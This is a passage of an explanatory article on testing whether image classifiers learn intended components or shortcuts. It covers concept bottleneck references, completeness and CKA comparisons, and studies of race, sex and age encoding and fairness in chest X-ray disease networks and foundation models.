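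Koh and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment in which they swapped the birds' backgrounds. The bottlenecks got 6.9 to 7.2% of the attributes wrong on these images, about twice as many as on ordinary photographs. The component predictors had probably learned to rely partly on the background, although cutting out and pasting the birds may also have made them harder to recognise.

### When the components are the label in another form

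The bird dataset has a more basic problem as a source of references, because all birds of a species have the same attribute annotations. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species to clean up noisy annotations by non-experts. Opsahl and Antun found that a simple classifier could then identify the species from the true attributes with 100% accuracy, so the list of attributes is effectively a code for the species.

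Like the probes discussed earlier, a component-supervised network can predict the attributes by recognising the species and outputting that species' attribute list. This would also explain why saliency maps for wing pattern highlight the whole bird. Recognising the species even helps when the annotation includes something the image doesn't show, such as the colour of a hidden belly. A network that learns only species has learned everything it needs to predict the attributes, so if it resembles the reference, this may only mean that both networks recognise species.

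Opsahl and Antun conclude that their bottleneck models didn't learn the bird attributes properly. About half of the images had 15 or more mistakes, which they consider about as bad as guessing, since most attributes are absent from most birds. Koh and colleagues' results imply only three or four mistakes per image. The attributes may be ambiguous, but much of the difference is probably because Opsahl and Antun used a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18, while Koh and colleagues fine-tuned a larger network.

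The knee X-rays make a better test because each image has its own annotations, so two knees with the same grade can have different findings. Opsahl and Antun point out that access to this dataset is restricted and processing it takes several terabytes of memory. They offer a synthetic alternative, ConceptShapes, whose images contain two shapes and have components such as colour and outline. Researchers can adjust how strongly the components depend on the class, from not at all to completely, so they could find the point at which a reference starts to predict the class instead of the components. But the class is the pair of shapes, and the components only correlate with it, so ConceptShapes can't show whether a network computes its label from the components.

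### Missing components and other routes to the label

A reference network trained on an incomplete list of components may encode the missing one in units meant for the others. Mahinpei and colleagues repeated their experiment with three independent components but supervised only two of them. The best possible AUROC for the label from the true values of those two is 0.875, but the joint bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two units predicted the missing component with an AUROC of about 0.75, up from roughly 0.65 when all three components had their own units. Adding a spare unit didn't help because it didn't consistently encode the missing component.

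Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score to detect such gaps. If *y* is the label, *c* the listed components and *x* the image, the score is:

C = I(*y*; *c*) / I(*y*; *c*, *x*)

The score is the share of the available information about the label that the listed components contain. For the AND label, listing both digits gives 1, and listing only A gives 0.31/0.81, or 0.38. For XOR, listing only A gives 0, although the label can't be computed without A. A low score means something is missing, but it doesn't show that the listed components are irrelevant.

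To make up for missing components, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of extra yes-or-no units that learn whatever else helps predict the label. This worked with hard values, and correcting the named components still worked well. In a reference network, though, the side channel is another source of label information. Researchers should leave it out of the activations they compare, but training it on the label may still affect the layers it shares with the component predictor.

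Even a complete list describes only one way to compute the label. A network could compute AND from "at least one digit is 1" and "exactly one digit is 1", since both digits are 1 when the first is true and the second is false. A layer with one unit for each of these features has a CKA of 0.25 with a reference that encodes A and B, compared with 0.47 for a layer that encodes only the AND label. Researchers can't detect this problem from a completeness score of 1. They can also train references on plausible alternatives if experts can name them, but no list will cover every valid way to compute the label.

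### Choosing a reference

The next table summarises how the main options deal with these problems. "Label kept out" means that the reference is not trained on the label. The label still correlates naturally with its components, and no reference can remove that correlation.

| Reference | Label kept out | Components certain to be present | Covers unlisted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network per component | yes | no | no |
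| Multitask, components only | yes | no | no |
| Multitask, components and label | no | no | partly |
| Soft joint bottleneck | no | no | partly, mixed into the named units |
| Hard values from an independent bottleneck | yes | no | no |
| True component values | yes | yes, if the annotations are right | no |

A multitask network takes less compute to train than one network per component, but an easy component can dominate training. Adding the label as an output helps the network keep useful features that the component list omits, but it also raises the score of a network that encodes only the label. A soft joint bottleneck has the same drawback, and the label is harder to notice there because it has no output unit of its own.

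The true component values avoid both leakage and wrong predictions. Researchers can scale them to equal variance and use them as the reference matrix in CKA, as in the digit examples with A and B. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) found that a label-based baseline had a lower oracle impurity score than concept embedding models on most datasets.

The drawback is that a real hidden layer always contains information besides the components, such as stroke thickness, so even a network that has learned the components perfectly won't score 1. The component-supervised network is still useful here, because its score against the true values shows what a label-only network could reasonably achieve. A probe is the better test for components that have little variance in the label-only network.

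A network supervised on random attributes is a useful control. It should have as many attributes as there are components, and they should be equally common. With the digits, only A, B and the XOR split the four combinations into equal halves, so a random pair could be A and the XOR, or B and the XOR. The table gives the CKA of three ideal layers with each reference.

| Content of the layer | Reference (A, B) | Reference (A, XOR) | Reference (B, XOR) |
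|---|---|---|---|
| AND label only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| A only | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The layer that encodes only the label matches all three references equally well, so its score of 0.47 does not reflect the digits themselves. Only the layer that encodes both A and B matches the real components clearly better than either alternative.

For the birds, researchers could train a second reference network on a random list of attributes for each species. A label-only network that recognises species without detecting wings or beaks should resemble this network about as much as it resembles the one trained on the real attributes. Random attributes may be harder to learn, because the species that share one have no matching visual pattern in common. Researchers should therefore compare the two similarity scores only if the random reference predicts its own attributes about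 as accurately as the real one does.

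## What has the comparison shown on chest X-rays?

The best-developed practical use of the comparison is on chest X-rays. Researchers want to know whether a network trained only to detect disease also learns to recognise a patient's race or sex, and whether its diagnoses depend on them. Race and sex are not components of the label, and a radiologist looking for fluid around the lungs needs neither, so a network that relies on them is probably using a shortcut. The inference is the same as for bone spurs or digits, with a network trained on race or sex as the reference, but here researchers hope the disease network has not learned the feature.

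### Reading race from an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves. On chest X-rays, the networks' AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance, even on datasets they hadn't trained on. Known differences between the groups didn't explain this accuracy. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, diagnoses at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and build together at most 0.65.

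This may not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race less accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. Those predictions also generalised poorly between institutions and seemed to come from confounders.

Gichoya and colleagues go further and write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes". They base this on earlier reports of unequal performance, such as *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which found that classifiers consistently missed disease more often in under-served groups. Unequal performance and the success of networks trained on race don't together establish that conclusion. The pixels contain information about race, but a disease network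 may ignore it and perform worse for one group for some other reason.

### What disease training adds

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) examined the disease networks themselves. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect 14 conditions on each of two public collections, CheXpert (127,118 X-rays) and MIMIC-CXR (183,207 X-rays). They then froze the layers and ran a transfer test for race and sex. An early version of the study by Gichoya and colleagues had used this test as evidence that disease networks use cues to race in their decisions.

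Glocker and colleagues ran the same test on networks that could not have learned such a shortcut. The first was trained to detect disease using only White patients or, for the sex test, only male patients. The second was trained only on ImageNet's everyday photographs, and the third had random weights. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged over Asian, Black and White patients.

| Training of the network | Race, CheXpert | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Sex, CheXpert | Sex, MIMIC-CXR |
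|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Disease, one group only | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Disease, all patients | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Race only, or sex only | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disease, race and sex | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ImageNet row is the best floor, because the disease networks started from those weights. Disease training raised the AUROC for race by about 0.01, while training on race raised it by almost 0.2. On CheXpert, the disease network covers about 4% of the gap in race AUROC between the ImageNet network and the race-trained one, but it would cover almost a third if the gap were measured from the random network. The gain for sex was 0.01 to 0.02, and it disappeared when Glocker and colleagues used a ResNet-34, where the disease network scored 0.89 and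 the ImageNet network 0.90.

General-purpose image features already contained nearly all the information about race that a linear output could read from the disease networks. The network trained only on White patients supports this. It could not have learned a link between race and disease, yet race was about as easy to read from it as from the network trained on all patients.

These results don't show that the disease networks ignored race, since a network can use information that it didn't have to learn. Glocker and colleagues illustrate the problem with a layer of two units, in which an object's colour depends on the sum of the units and its shape depends on their difference. A new output layer can predict the shape perfectly from these units, although shape has no effect on the colour prediction. Glocker and colleagues compare the transfer test to a medical test with 100% sensitivity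 and unknown specificity. The sensitivity is 100% only for features that the output layer uses, because earlier layers can use a feature and discard it before the last layer, as the small XOR networks showed.

### Inside the multitask network

Glocker and colleagues also trained a multitask network on disease, race and sex together. Its AUROC for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was 0.86 on CheXpert, compared with 0.87 for the disease-only network. Both networks scored 0.90 on MIMIC-CXR. Training explicitly on race and sex might have improved these scores if those features helped to predict disease.

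Glocker and colleagues consider the objection that the extra labels would add nothing if the disease-only network already recognised race and sex. They reply that race and sex would then be as easy to read from the disease-only network as from the multitask one, but they were harder to read, with gaps of about 0.17 for race and 0.07 for sex. This rules out equally strong encoding, but the disease-only network could still have relied on the weaker information it had.

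Glocker and colleagues then compared the layers' principal directions. In the disease-only network, the direction with the most variance separated patients with and without disease, and plots showed no obvious pattern for race or sex. In the multitask network, patients separated by sex along the first direction, by disease along the second, and by race mainly along the third and fourth. This separation along different directions suggests that the network could predict disease largely without race or sex. The right angles between the directions are not evidence for this, because principal directions are always at right angles. Glocker and colleagues didn't compute a similarity score between the networks. A CKA with this multitask reference would have depended heavily on sex, for the same reason that an easy feature can dominate a reference for digits.

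The outputs were more concerning than the plots. Even on a balanced test set, the disease-only network's scores for pleural effusion were distributed differently for Black patients than for White or Asian patients (p < 0.001). Its scores for "no finding", the label for an X-ray without disease, differed between Asian patients and both other groups. Neither output differed significantly between men and women.

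### Balancing the test patients

The makeup of the test set may also cause unequal error rates. In CheXpert, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than the other groups, and fewer of them had pleural effusion. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the test patients so that the racial groups had equal weight and similar ages and rates of disease.

Each network's threshold was set so that 20% of all patients with some finding would wrongly get "no finding". Among Black patients, this error rate was 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC-CXR. After resampling, it fell to 20% and 21%. Most of the apparent underdiagnosis therefore came from differences between the patient groups in the test data. The gap for pleural effusion stayed almost the same. After resampling, the CheXpert network detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

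Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but they acknowledge that they could have missed weak use. They also point out that resampling can't correct wrong labels. If doctors had systematically misdiagnosed one group, a network could reproduce those mistakes without using race.

### Changing how strongly a network encodes an attribute

Comparing fixed networks leaves open whether the encoded attribute affects their predictions. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, deliberately changed the encoding and measured what happened to the errors. They call the method ShorT, and it works as follows:

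1. Build a multitask network with one output for the disease and one for the attribute, such as age.
2. During training, multiply the age output's effect on the shared layers by a number *s*. The shared layers then follow the gradient of the disease error plus *s* times the gradient of the age error. A positive *s* strengthens the encoding of age, a negative *s* weakens it, and zero gives a disease-only network.
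3. Fit a linear probe for age to the last hidden layer of each finished network. A larger error means weaker encoding.
4. Measure how much the disease output's error rates change with the patient's age, and test whether this unfairness rises and falls with the encoding.

The number *s* is like the weight λ in a jointly trained concept bottleneck, except that it can be negative. Brown and colleagues used 25 values of *s* and five random seeds, giving 125 networks for each test.

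For pleural effusion, Brown and colleagues used X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Age predictions from disease-only networks were off by an average of 11.9 years, compared with 6.4 years for networks trained on age and 13.6 years for always guessing the mean. They also dropped some patients from the training data to create one set with a large age difference between patients with and without effusion, and another with almost none. The table also includes a separate test on a skin-condition network. A negative correlation means that networks with weaker age encoding were fairer.

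| Training data | Mean age difference | Correlation between age error and unfairness | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, balanced | near 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The first three rows are a good check of the method because Brown and colleagues controlled the shortcut, and the correlation grew with it. The same experiment shows that how well a network encodes age is, on its own, a poor guide to how much its performance depends on age. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by about 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and 47% after biased training.

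In the acne test, the networks strongly encoded age, which was also strongly linked to the condition, and they were much less sensitive for older patients. Yet changing the encoding of age had no significant effect on fairness. Brown and colleagues suggest that acne may look different in older people or that the data contained too few of them. But the acne result of −0.177 is not much weaker than the −0.224 they count as shortcut learning for effusion, so a small effect may have gone undetected.

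They also tested race on CheXpert, with an enlarged heart as the disease. Networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair (correlation 0.469, p < 0.001), and some networks were fairer than the disease-only ones and at least as accurate. This is stronger evidence of a racial shortcut than Glocker and colleagues found, but it concerns a different disease and a different measure. An unbalanced test set alone is unlikely to explain the result, since all the networks used the same test set.

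### Why intervening helps, and where it falls short

Two disease networks from different hospitals may differ in how strongly they encode race and how fair they are, but they also differ in their patients, scanners and labels. ShorT keeps the data, architecture and disease label the same while varying *s*. If unfairness changes with *s*, something that *s* changed must affect the predictions. If the network encodes the attribute but doesn't use it, changing the encoding should have little effect on fairness.

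Signs of ageing and signs of disease overlap on an X-ray, so training a network to lose information about age can also remove evidence of disease. With the original effusion data, weakening the age encoding made the networks slightly fairer but less accurate. Brown and colleagues define shortcut learning as an effect that harms fairness without considerably improving performance, so someone has to decide how much lost accuracy is acceptable.

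The result also applies to a training setup rather than a single trained network. Brown and colleagues say that the test detects shortcut learning but doesn't measure its strength. The test needs a wide range of encoding strengths and enough patients in every group to measure fairness reliably. Because the probe is linear, a negative *s* might hide the attribute from the probe without removing it.

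The method would also have to change to test a component. A network can in principle detect effusion without using information about the patient's race, but it can't predict the AND label perfectly without using the left digit. Suppressing A would therefore reduce accuracy on the label even if an ordinary label-only network never represented A separately.

### Foundation models and newer tests

Recent studies mostly examine foundation models, large networks pretrained once and reused for many tasks. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) applied their inspection method to one such model in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that the differences between racial groups were more pronounced in that model than in a network trained to detect a single disease. It also interprets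 the earlier ImageNet comparison as a sign that racial shortcut learning was minor, if it occurred at all.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports less reassuring results. It extends the frozen-layer test to eye and skin images, finds that the disease networks encode substantial information about age, race and sex, and links this encoding to fairness gaps.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, found that how strongly a model encodes a patient characteristic can differ from how much a linear disease classifier uses it. They used 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR and six foundation models that had not been trained on them. For each of 24 patient attributes, they subtracted the part of the activations that the attribute predicted linearly, retrained a linear disease classifier,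 and recorded how far its AUROC fell.

| Attribute | AUROC for reading the attribute | Fall in disease AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The attributes with the strongest statistical link to the predicted disease mattered most, and the strength of that link explained about half of the variation in how much performance fell. The gap in disease AUROC between racial groups averaged 0.069, far larger than the effect of removing race.

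These small falls were measured after retraining, and the new classifier can replace the removed information with other features. The test therefore measures whether a classifier needs information about race, not whether the original one used it. The removal was also only linear, and a small nonlinear network could still predict race with an AUROC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues repeated the test for five attributes with a nonlinear method. The ranking was the same, with sex and race lowest, but removing those two had a small effect with this method.

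Askari and Golnari (2026) report in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* that removing linear information about sex, race and age from foundation models reduced age-related gaps in underdiagnosis on CheXpert. Kim and colleagues had removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age, and found that the gaps between age groups did not narrow. The studies removed different attributes and measured different gaps. Askari and Golnari counted errors at a fixed threshold, while Kim and colleagues compared AUROCs. If a network raises every older patient's disease score by the same small amount, the error rates at a fixed threshold change but the AUROC within each age group does not. Removing age could therefore narrow the gap in error rates without changing the gap in AUROC.

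Researchers can also test whether a network relies on a shortcut by looking only at its predictions. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes networks trained to detect pleural effusion on data in which the researchers had linked the disease to the patient's sex. The shortcut's effect became clear when the test data reversed that link, so that a network relying on sex would tend to give the wrong diagnosis.
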